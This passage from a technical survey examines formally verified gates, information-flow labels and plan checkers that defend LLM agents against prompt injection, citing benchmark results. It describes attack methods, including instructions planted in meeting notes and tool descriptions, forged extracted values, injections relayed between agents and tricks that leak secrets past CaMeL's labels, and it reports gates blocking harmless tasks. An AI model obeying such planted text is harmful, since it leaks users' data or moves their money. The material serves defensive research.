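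A policy contains rules of three kinds. A *permit* places a call in a class of actions that the agent may take at all, and a call with no permit fails by default. A *requirement* is a further condition, for instance that the booking belongs to the logged-in customer. A *forbid* rules an action out regardless of anything else. For a proposed call with its facts and history, written together as c, the decision is:

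allow ⇔ (some permit holds for c) and (every applicable requirement holds for c) and (no applicable forbid holds for c) and (the evaluation produced no error)

A broad permit therefore cannot override an unmet requirement.

An airline that wants to count a gate in its safety argument needs the gate to refuse the call when it fails. Suppose a rule forbids refunds on bookings the airline has flagged for fraud, and the flag is missing from the record. A careless program might treat the missing flag as "not flagged" and let the refund through. LeanGuard treats missing or malformed data as an error and refuses the call. The gates that Reddy and colleagues built instead let the call go ahead if they crash, which avoids new false blocks but gives an attacker a reason to look for inputs that crash them.

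Rules can refer to the past through three operators. PREVIOUS means that a condition held at the last relevant event, ONCE means that it held at some earlier time, and SINCE means that it has held continuously since some earlier event. The airline could use ONCE to require that the agent has looked up a booking before cancelling it. A rule can also be limited to events for one customer or one booking, so that looking up the March flight does not allow the agent to cancel Friday's.

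The researchers gave this language a second, independent definition in temporal logic, a branch of logic for statements about time. They proved that the running code agrees with that definition for every policy and every history. The central theorem is that if LeanGuard returns "allow", the call satisfies the policy under the independent definition. Lean checks the proofs once, when the developers build the policy, so checking them adds no delay to individual calls.

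This proof is much stronger evidence than testing, and it comes close to what Anderson asked of a reference monitor, a mechanism small enough to prove correct. But it covers only the gate's decision, so the agent as a whole obeys the policy only if the adapter reports the database accurately and every call that matters goes through the gate. The proof also cannot show that the policy expresses what the airline wants. For the τ²-bench tests, the researchers turned the parts of the written policies that a gate can check into 45 rules, in 583 lines of Lean. A model drafted the rules and people corrected them, but the proof would not reveal a rule that both had missed. The proof also doesn't cover how a customer's words in a chat become a recorded confirmation.

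### Forbidden calls and flagged conversations

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks. Each model did every task without a gate, with a gate that only reported a refusal, and with a gate that also identified the broken rule and gave a hint.

Without the gate, the models carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, compared with none when the gate was in place. The 33 calls came from 28 of 1,390 conversations, or 2.0%. Seventeen broke rules about the order of actions, and 14 broke rules about the current state of a record. The true number without the gate is probably higher, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had given consent.

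That zero is true by construction, as the researchers acknowledge, because the same policy defines which calls are forbidden and decides which calls run. Any other result would have meant a bug or a bypass. The test confirms that the software worked as designed in these runs, but it isn't independent evidence that the policy catches the harmful calls.

As a second measure, independent of the Lean policy, the researchers had a model read each conversation and judge whether any completed call broke the original written policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the gate, 5.6% with the gate, and 6.5% with the gate and feedback. The difference between the last two figures could be chance. The gate seems to have prevented a substantial share of the violations, but the judge is fallible. It was also the largest of the five tested models, so some of the conversations it judged were its own.

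In the runs with feedback, the judge still flagged 97 calls, all of which LeanGuard had allowed. These calls help show which violations the gate misses. About a third involved conduct that the Lean policy has no rule for, such as handing a customer to a human agent too early. Most of the others involved rules in the policy that the judge and the gate applied differently. In some of these, the judge was wrong because it had no access to the database, for example when LeanGuard allowed roaming for a phone line that was abroad. In others, the gate had relied on a faulty record of the customer's consent.

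The calls that LeanGuard stopped in the two guarded conditions show the kinds of mistakes these models make. A call can count in more than one row.

| Reason for stopping the call | Calls | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authority | 572 | Changing a booking without the customer's confirmation |
| Invalid call | 551 | Using a tool that belongs to the customer's own phone |
| Wrong order | 411 | Acting before identifying the customer |
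| Prohibited by the policy | 313 | Cancelling a ticket that does not qualify |
| Wrong state | 157 | Returning an order that has not arrived |
| Adapter fault | 72 | An error in handling the precision of a price |

About one in seven of these refusals had no basis in what the businesses had asked for. The 72 adapter faults were failures of the gate's own supporting code, and another 164 calls broke no rules except two that the researchers had made stricter than the written policy.

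The gate modestly reduced the share of tasks completed, from 72.7% to 68.9% when it only refused calls and to 70.9% when it also explained why. The drop to 70.9% is small enough that it could be due to chance. Retail fell more than average, from 73.9% to 66.0% even with explanations.

A formal policy also lets a program look for a correction to a refused call. The researchers wrote a search that makes small changes to the call and tries to prove that the policy would accept the result. It succeeded for 88 of the 252 refusals that came from a wrong argument, usually within a few milliseconds. In 64 cases, the correction was to send a refund to the original payment method. The search ran only on recorded conversations, so nobody has yet measured whether it would help an agent at work. A call that the policy accepts may also be the wrong one. For example, if a booking cannot be cancelled, the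 search could change the call to cancel a different booking.

### A policy that allows only reading

The same researchers tested LeanGuard against deliberate attacks with DTap, a benchmark that includes simulated companies, hospitals and law firms. In direct attacks, the harmful request comes in the user's message, and in indirect attacks, someone plants it in data the agent reads. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%.

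But the agents in this test had permission only to read the customer's own records and public data, and the gate blocked every attempt to change anything. As a result, success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In travel, finance and law it fell to zero, because the agent could not make a booking or place a trade. About half of the lost tasks came from the medical domain, where the gate blocked even patient registration. Without that domain, success fell from 60.2% to 24.3%.

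Telecom is the encouraging exception, where the success rate on harmless tasks stayed at about 75% while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. These harmless tasks rarely require changes. An agent that only answers questions could reasonably claim this level of protection, but the refund agent has to send money. Its safety argument therefore needs results from a policy that permits genuine refunds, which would also give attackers more opportunities.

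In 289 cases, an attack succeeded even though the agent could not change anything. The agent had made either no permitted calls or only calls that read data, so the harm was in its reply. Agents misstated a bill, asked for passport or card details under a false pretext, or gave a manipulated diagnosis. Of the direct attacks that tried to make a medical agent ignore a patient's allergy, 26.4% still succeeded. The airline therefore cannot claim that its gate prevents false statements about refunds.

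### Policies for each task and policies with exceptions

LeanGuard applies one fixed policy to every conversation. That suits an airline with written rules, but a personal assistant may book a flight in the morning and sort email in the afternoon. A policy broad enough for both tasks would allow too much during either one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a new policy for each request.

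Its rules name a tool and set conditions on the arguments, such as allowing a message only if the recipient is Alice. Forbid rules take precedence over allow rules, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A model drafts the first policy from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions automatically, then compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

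A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that it allows nothing new. Anything wider needs approval. Even if a planted instruction fools the model that writes the policy, it cannot extend the agent's permissions unless someone agrees.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. In this test the researchers set the system to approve every extension, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing. The low attack rate came from enforcing policies that a model had written, and the first draft of those policies alone brought the rate down to 2.5%. A safety argument based on the 1.0% therefore depends on a learned part, and basing it on the solver instead would require evidence that a competent person reviews the extensions.

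*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that malicious tool results could lead the update step to loosen those policies. It also notes that Progent does not address attacks on the agent's text. Shi and colleagues accept this limit and add that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs, such as steering a shopping agent towards the attacker's product.

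Progent also did little to enforce rules about order and state. When Sankar and colleagues tried it on τ²-bench, calls that the Lean policy forbids took effect in 2.6% of conversations, compared with 2.0% without any gate, a difference that could be chance. Most of these calls broke rules about order or state, such as acting on a phone line before identifying the customer. Progent's conditions refer only to the arguments of the current call, so they cannot directly express such a rule. The comparison favours LeanGuard, since LeanGuard's own policy determined which calls counted as violations.

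*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) allows any action that triggers no rule. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In the main example, when the agent is about to transfer money, the rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, requires the user to confirm. Allowing actions by default makes AgentSpec easy to add to an existing agent, but the safety argument then depends on the rules covering every dangerous action. If the system refused actions by default, a forgotten rule would usually block a harmless action instead of letting a harmful one through.

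Wang and colleagues report that their rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions and every hazardous action in tests with simulated household robots. A rule can also respond by asking a language model to examine its own plan. Such a rule has a programmed trigger and a learned decision, so the airline would need evidence about the model to support it.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces each proposed tool call to a short record whose fields have a limited set of possible values. The fields include whether the task permits the tool and whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Before deployment, a solver searches all possible records for any that the policy would allow even though they break a stated security rule. Developers deploy the policy only if there are none. The guarantee covers every possible record, but a model fills in some of the values at run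 time. If the model marks an attacker's card number as coming from the customer, the verified policy will approve the payment.

On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against ActGov with any of four models, while 3.1% to 6.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence. The gate also made the agents less useful. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, for example, success on tasks without an attack fell from 87.8% to 75.5%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where legitimate tasks often require the agent to follow outside content, the same model completed 60.0% of tasks with ActGov and 21.7% with Progent.

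When Zhang and colleagues applied a policy developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, attacks still failed, but the agent completed only 10.0% of its harmless tasks. An operator that adds new tools to an agent should therefore expect to rewrite and retest the policy, even if few attacks succeed under the old one.

### Types that track what a program may touch

All these gates check one call at a time, with or without a record of earlier calls, but some harms arise only from a combination of calls. Reading a customer's passport number may be acceptable, and so may sending an email, but emailing the passport number is not. If the agent writes its steps as a single program, a compiler can check the combination before anything runs.

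*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with Scala 3, an existing programming language. In its system, TACIT, the agent submits short Scala programs instead of individual tool calls. A program can open a file or contact a website only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable value that grants that particular access. Scala's type checker records which capabilities each piece of code uses.

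Secret data arrives in a wrapper called Classified. Code may process the contents only with functions whose type shows that they use no capabilities at all:

map : (T → U) → Classified[U]

Here T is the type of the secret, U is the type of the result, and the plain arrow marks a function with no access to files, networks or other outside resources. Such a function could extract the expiry date from a passport record, and the date would stay in the wrapper. A function that wrote the passport number to a file would use a file capability, so its type would not match and the compiler would reject the whole program. If the program prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents but the model receives only asterisks.

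The researchers gave two models a project with secret files and tried to extract the secrets through planted instructions and openly malicious requests. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with two of the 11 malicious requests and MiniMax M2.5 with eight. With it, neither model leaked a secret in any of 131 trials, so the protection no longer depended on which model was in use. The trials checked that the implementation worked, while the general claim rests on the type system.

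Writing typed programs did not seem to hurt the agents' performance. On τ²-bench, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with typed programs than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of software repairs, one model scored slightly lower (41.7% against 43.3%).

In exchange, the safety argument relies on the Scala compiler, the system that runs the programs and a library of about 1,000 lines through which all access passes. The library is small enough to review closely, but the compiler is far larger and its capability tracking is still experimental. The guarantee also weakens when the agent starts an outside program, because Scala's types do not apply there. Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox for that case. They also exclude timing leaks, where a program reveals a secret by how long it takes to run.

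Their types control access and information flow, but the correctness of the agent's choices depends on the model, so a program that cancels the wrong Lisbon flight still compiles.

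## Keeping untrusted data from steering the agent's program

TACIT checks an agent's whole program before it runs, but the model may have read an attacker's text before writing that program. A stricter design has the model write the program from the user's request alone and tracks where untrusted text goes while the program runs. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL does not rely on the model to resist prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) supports that choice by showing that attacks tailored to each defence bypassed twelve recent defences, including models trained to ignore planted instructions.

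### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL divides the learned work between a privileged model, which plans the task and never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. He acknowledges a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in the pattern in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). An attacker cannot make the quarantined model call a tool, but can make it return a false value, such as the wrong email address, which the agent then uses. CaMeL adds labels and policies to address this flaw.

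Suppose a manager at the airline types, "Send Bob the document he asked for at our last meeting. His address is in the meeting notes." An attacker has planted an instruction in those notes. The request goes through six steps.

1. Learned: the privileged model reads the request and the list of tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen the notes.

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
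address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

2. Programmed: an interpreter, the program that runs this code line by line, reads the notes into a variable. It attaches a label to the variable. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), a label records where a value came from and who may read it.
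3. Learned: the quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address and a document name. The program can demand a fixed format, so the address must at least look like an email address.
4. Programmed: the interpreter labels both results as coming from the notes. A value z computed from x and y inherits the origins of both, and only people who may read both may read z:

   sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

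   readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

5. Programmed: before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the tool, its arguments and their labels. Here the policy always allows reading. It allows an email only to a trusted address whose owner may read the attachment.
6. Programmed: the interpreter makes the call, refuses it, or asks the manager to approve an unknown address.

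Which component stops the attack depends on what the attacker wrote. If the notes contain the instruction "forward every file to this address", the quarantined model may try to follow it. But the model has no tools and the program sends only one email, so the program's structure is enough to stop this attack.

If the notes list the attacker's address as Bob's, the quarantined model returns it and the program passes it on, so only the policy can stop the email. The policy would also hold up an email to Bob's real address if the manager had never written to him before, because that address comes from the same untrusted notes.

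If the notes say that Bob asked for the airline's salary list, the policy blocks the email unless Bob is allowed to read that list. If he is, CaMeL does not stop the agent from sending him the wrong document.

### What the labels guarantee and what they leave open

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's protection of the program as control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new one. The policies limit which data may reach which tool. An airline can make both claims without evidence about either model if the interpreter works, the tools label their data correctly and the policies match what the airline wants.

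Control-flow integrity gives little protection if the program has a branch for every tool and untrusted data can choose among them. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies turned off on a task that tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named, so the attacker's text chose the tool without changing the program.

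Some risks remain even when the policies are on. As with TACIT, the program may not do what the user meant. The quarantined model may also return a false value, whether or not an attacker is involved. A label shows that an amount came from an email, but not whether the amount is right.

User approval is another weak point. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's warning about user fatigue, and Anthropic's 93% approval rate suggests the warning is justified. Approval can fail even when the user reads every word. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), Alice approves a reply that her agent is about to send. If her approval covers whatever email the agent sends next, an injected instruction can make the agent send out her private data first, and the monitor then blocks the reply she approved. Tying the approval to the exact text of the reply prevents this.

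CaMeL also trusts whoever makes the request. That is reasonable for the manager, but the refund agent takes requests from the public. A dishonest customer would be writing the text that the privileged model turns into a program, so the airline would still need its refund gate.

The programmed part has also had faults. If a program emails an outsider only when an account balance is high, the email reveals the balance, so CaMeL blocks it. But suppose the program sets a variable called "rich" to true, changes it to false if the balance is low, and then sends the email if "rich" is still true. When the balance is high, the line that changes the variable never runs, so the interpreter never labels the variable as secret and the email goes out.

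Garby and colleagues found two more gaps. CaMeL restarts failed programs from ordinary Python code that doesn't track labels, so each blocked attempt can leak one bit, and repeated attempts can leak a whole secret. Inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could also make it count as trusted.

An attacker who controls only a document cannot write the program, so the variable trick depends on the privileged model happening to write unsuitable code. That may be rare, but an airline that dismisses the leak for that reason is again relying on the model for safety. Garby and colleagues instead designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and gave a computer-checked proof that its labels account for these indirect paths. The proof does not cover what an observer can learn from a program that never finishes.

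### Results on AgentDojo

Two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation on AgentDojo, according to Garby and colleagues. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a document, which the attacker controls. Debenedetti and colleagues place this outside their threat model, the set of attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop. The agent is doing what the user asked when it follows the document and pays the attacker. The other was a scoring error, in which the agent quoted a hotel review word for word and AgentDojo counted the attack as a success because the answer contained the attacker's text.

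Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without its policies. Some attack runs did not finish, so the last column covers only those that did.

| Model | Policies | Harmless task runs completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
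| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policies stopped a handful of attacks and nearly halved the number of completed tasks, but the benchmark probably underrepresents the attacks that the policies are meant to stop. Much of AgentDojo's planted text tells the agent to do something extra. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, a sensible program for the user's task never contains the call that the attacker needs, so the structure alone defeats the attack. An attacker who knew how CaMeL works would instead forge the value that the program is about to extract, and only a policy can stop that.

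Tests on all four of AgentDojo's task suites show a similar loss of completed tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL with its policies enabled let 0.4% of attacks succeed and completed 40.4% of harmless tasks with one of the models tested. Progent, which writes a new policy for each request, let 5.4% succeed and completed 82.1%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59.

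CaMeL also uses more computing power. For the median AgentDojo task, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

### FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model has to plan the whole task without seeing any results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the model choose each step after seeing some of the earlier results. FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. It also labels the conversation with the model, which becomes untrusted as soon as the model sees anything untrusted.

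To keep the conversation trusted, FIDES hides untrusted data from the model. When a tool returns a list of emails, for example, the model receives the trusted fields and a variable name in place of each untrusted one. It can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents. It can also query a quarantined model about the contents, or open the variable, which makes the conversation untrusted.

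Before each tool call, a programmed policy engine can apply two rules:

- A call with consequences, such as a payment, must come from a trusted conversation and have trusted arguments.
- If S is the set of people who may read a piece of data and R is the set of people who would receive it, the call may go ahead only if R ⊆ S.

FIDES can also account for how much information an untrusted answer could carry. Suppose the refund agent needs to know whether the notes field of a booking mentions a medical emergency. The quarantined model is allowed to answer only yes or no, and a policy may accept that single bit in an otherwise trusted conversation. An attacker can make the answer false but cannot use it to supply a card number. Costa and colleagues designed this feature but left it out of their AgentDojo tests.

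In those tests, which used GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policies, and none against FIDES with them. The researchers reached these counts by reviewing AgentDojo's scoring by hand. AgentDojo's scoring had marked three attacks on the full system as successful, but the researchers judged these harmless or wrongly scored.

With policies on, FIDES completed between 41% (travel) and 59% (office work) of tasks. The ordinary agent completed between 70% and 98.8% with no protection. With the policies applied, the ordinary agent completed only 20% of the Slack tasks and 37.5% of the banking tasks, so hiding data clearly helps.

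Some of the lost tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. A stronger reasoning model, o1, raised the travel result from 41% to 68%. Better models cannot complete tasks that the policies forbid, such as reading a file and making the payment requested in it. This may be why CaMeL completed the same 18 of 48 banking runs with both of the newer models that Garby and colleagues tried.

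FIDES gives a weaker secrecy guarantee than LLMbda. It tracks data that moves directly, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues accepted this limitation because a stricter rule would forbid most outgoing calls once the agent had read anything secret.

CaMeL and FIDES also assume that tool descriptions are honest, although the planning model reads them and outsiders may write them. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) added instructions to the descriptions of rarely used tools. These instructions led agents to misuse other tools, such as the one for sending money, even when they never called the tool with the altered description. Progent and another system-level defence only partly stopped the attack. The researchers did not test CaMeL or FIDES, but neither would label a poisoned description as untrusted. An airline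 should write or review every description itself.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current language models, and they recommend building agents that can do less. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to partly achieve this.

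| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice through the user's request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a very limited answer | Falsify the answer about that document |
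| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles untrusted values only by name | Falsify a value |
| Code then execute | The model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Falsify a value, within the limits of any policies |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

The airline could use an action selector for refunds. The model would only choose between actions such as "show the refund form" and "show the baggage rules", and ordinary code would handle the form. The safety argument for payments would then not depend on the model, but the customer would have to find the right Lisbon booking without its help.

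Several patterns depend on limiting answers so that they cannot carry an instruction, but it is hard to say how limited the answers must be. One of the paper's case studies suggests showing a coding agent outside documentation only as a list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, is not convinced, because an attacker could choose a function name that reads like a command. A yes-or-no answer is much harder to exploit in this way.

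Dongol has proved a version of the principle for agents that fix their plan in advance. The proof compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. An agent is secure in this sense if it leaks nothing to an attacker that the reference agent would not also leak. This holds for every plan if the monitor permanently withdraws all the tools that an injection could call, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted data. If the monitor withdraws them later, an injected call can run before they are withdrawn.

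The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. It also covers only leaks, so the airline could cite it for protecting passport numbers but not for preventing a fraudulent refund that reveals no secret. An agent that must send money after reading untrusted text cannot give up its payment tool, so it has to rely on policies for that tool.

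### Text that passes from one agent to another

Large agent systems often have one agent that instructs others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system from three agents, each protected by CaMeL's program structure but with no policies set. They asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

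The coordinating agent fetched the data and had its quarantined model write the summary. It then put the summary into a request asking a third agent to send it to Julie. Each agent followed its own program exactly, but the third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the attacker.

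The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. On an extended version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% average understates the risk because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it every time. An airline that connects several protected agents therefore needs evidence about the connections as well as each agent.

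### Exceptions to the labels

Labels tend to become more restrictive as data moves through a system, because combining data adds origins and removes permitted readers. Eventually the agent may lose the ability to do much with any of its data. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this "label creep" in systems of different sizes and layouts. The layout made a large difference, but no layout prevented the loss completely. The researchers conclude that such systems also need a way to relax labels.

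The safety argument depends partly on whoever or whatever decides these exceptions. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model call judges whether a proposed output is unrelated to the protected records, and the system releases the output if the answer is "safe". The labels are programmed, but the claim that secrets don't leak now depends on a learned model. People can write the exceptions into each tool's policy instead, but *SPA* (2026) points out that the guarantee then depends on every policy being correct.

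Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, lets the planning model mark exceptions in its program, where untrusted data will be treated as trusted. The model has to do this before it sees the data, so planted text cannot influence which exceptions it makes. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on the task where the user asks the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies. When the researchers removed the exceptions, the labels blocked that attack, but the agent could no longer do the task for an honest user either.

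## Plans that are verified before they run

Ray proved that a gate that must allow or block each call immediately cannot enforce a rule about what happens later. With a written plan, a program can check such rules by following every path through the plan before the agent calls any tool. The airline could require every plan that cancels a flight to end in either a refund or a message explaining why there is none. The program can also find points where the plan has no permitted next step, such as when a flight has been cancelled but a refund is no longer allowed.

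Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of this kind to CaMeL. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns the program that the privileged model writes into a map of the points it can reach and the steps between them. A model checker, a tool that searches such a map exhaustively, then tests it against rules in temporal logic. One rule, for an agent that handles security alerts, requires it to resolve or escalate every ticket it opens:

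AG(open ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate))

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "sooner or later on every path". If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns it, and the model uses it to repair the plan.

The researchers took a safe plan and wrote seven unsafe variants, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This gap is expected, because the researchers designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL's policies can express. A gate that keeps a log, such as LeanGuard, could catch most of the seven, including one that cuts a computer off from the network before confirming that it is the affected one. Only two rules clearly require checking the whole plan. One requires the agent to isolate the computer at some point, and the other forbids it to leave a ticket open.

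A check made in advance cannot use facts that are known only at run time. CaMeLoT could express 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL applies on AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts such as who can read a shared file when the plan runs, so CaMeL still checks them at run time.

Long plans are another difficulty. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no study that had model-checked plans of the length realistic software tasks require, which can be hundreds of actions. Simpler checks scale better. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a tool that examines workflow graphs, in which developers lay out an agent's steps in advance. The tool checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. Dead ends, unreachable exits and missing human approvals were common in 18 such workflows.

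### From planners to critics

Programs that plan existed long before language models. A classical planner receives an initial state s₀, a set of goal states G, and a list of actions, each with the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. Let f(s, a) be the state that results when action a runs in state s. A plan a₁, …, a_N is valid if

sᵢ = f(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) and the conditions of aᵢ hold in sᵢ₋₁, for every i from 1 to N, and s_N ∈ G

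The function f is a model of the domain, and "valid" always means valid according to that model.

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the search for a plan entirely to a classical planner. A human expert writes the domain file, which defines the actions. The language model translates the user's request into a problem file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The planner then finds a plan, and the model translates it back into ordinary language.

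On seven sets of robot tasks, GPT-4 alone, with one example in its prompt, found a correct plan for at most half the tasks in any set. LLM+P solved at least 85% of the tasks in five of the sets, 20% in another, and none in the last, where robots paint floor tiles. Most of its failures came from faulty problem files. In the tile tasks, for instance, the model left out which tiles were connected, so no plan could exist.

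An error of that kind is harmless, because the planner returns nothing. But a problem file can also be wrong and still solvable. If the model mistakenly listed the March flight to Lisbon for cancellation, the planner would return a valid plan for cancelling it.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework in which a language model generates a candidate plan and a set of critics tests it. The critics return any errors to the model, which revises the plan until it passes or the attempts run out. Hard critics check correctness, and in classical planning domains this can be done by VAL, a program that validates plans against a domain file. Soft critics assess style and may themselves be language models.

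About 12% of GPT-4's unaided plans ran without errors and reached the goal. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, the success rate rose to 82% in a world of stacked blocks and 70% in a logistics domain. In a version of the blocks world with misleading names, the rate was about 10%. The guarantee was the same in all three domains, because every plan returned had passed VAL. Asking GPT-4 to criticise its own answers gave no such guarantee, and on a graph-colouring task it made the results worse, because the model failed to recognise correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones.

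Later results contradict the first half of that paper's title. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several models on 360 new and much harder tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best classical planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini still solved 231 when all meaningful names were replaced with random strings. The study also ran every plan through the validator VAL, because a model that usually plans well doesn't guarantee that any particular plan is correct. Better models make an agent more useful, but the assurance that its plans are correct comes from the validator.

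Most users cannot write a domain file. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets people state their rules in ordinary language. A language model translates the rules into temporal logic and shows the user a plain-language version to confirm. The model checker PRISM then tests the plan against the rules, and the planning model has up to three attempts to produce one that passes.

Twelve people tried VeriPlan and rated it as more useful and better performing than a plain language model, but the study did not measure how often the plans were correct. This design could give a safety argument little support, because a language model also translates the plan into PRISM's notation. If that translation is wrong, PRISM checks a different plan. Users can also loosen a rule with a slider, which makes the checker less likely to test it. In the paper's example, a counsellor whose first attempts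 fail relaxes a hospital safety rule about escorting people one at a time. VeriPlan also does not check what happens when someone carries out the plan.

### How SOTERIA checks a cancellation

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, combine a verified plan with a runtime monitor. The planning model writes its plan directly in a small formal language, so no second translation comes between the plan and the check. The verifier works from two kinds of specification:

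- A *tool contract* has a precondition P, which the inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition Q, which the result should then satisfy. A payment tool may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and return a confirmation number.
- A *policy formula* constrains the sequence of calls. One airline formula requires the agent to check that no flight in a booking has already been flown before cancelling it.

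With c′ ≺ c meaning that call c′ comes before call c, that formula is:

for every call c to Cancel, there is a call c′ to No-Flown with c′ ≺ c, booking(c′) = booking(c) and result(c′) = true

A plan is a *guarded transition system*, a kind of flowchart. Its states are stages of the procedure, and its transitions are mostly tool calls. A transition can have a guard, which is a condition on the data collected so far that must hold before the agent may take that transition.

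Suppose a customer asks to cancel booking RES123, and the model writes this plan:

1. Look up the booking.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer made it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the booking and finish. Otherwise, stop and refuse.

For each state s, the verifier computes Σ(s), a formula that describes every combination of data a run could have when it reaches s. A tool call adds the tool's postcondition to Σ, and a branch adds its guard. SOTERIA then sends three conditions to Dafny, a program that searches for proofs automatically.

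The first is that every tool call satisfies its contract. For a call to tool a with arguments v under guard g:

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ(v)

The second is progress. Some run must be able to reach each state, so Σ(s) must not contradict itself. At least one way out must also be open:

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

The cancellation plan passes this test at its branch, because any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24.

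The third condition is that every policy formula holds wherever the plan can end. To express this, the verifier gives each path an imaginary log that records the order, arguments and results of its calls. It also tracks which tool results contributed to each value, so a formula can require a refund amount to come from the booking record.

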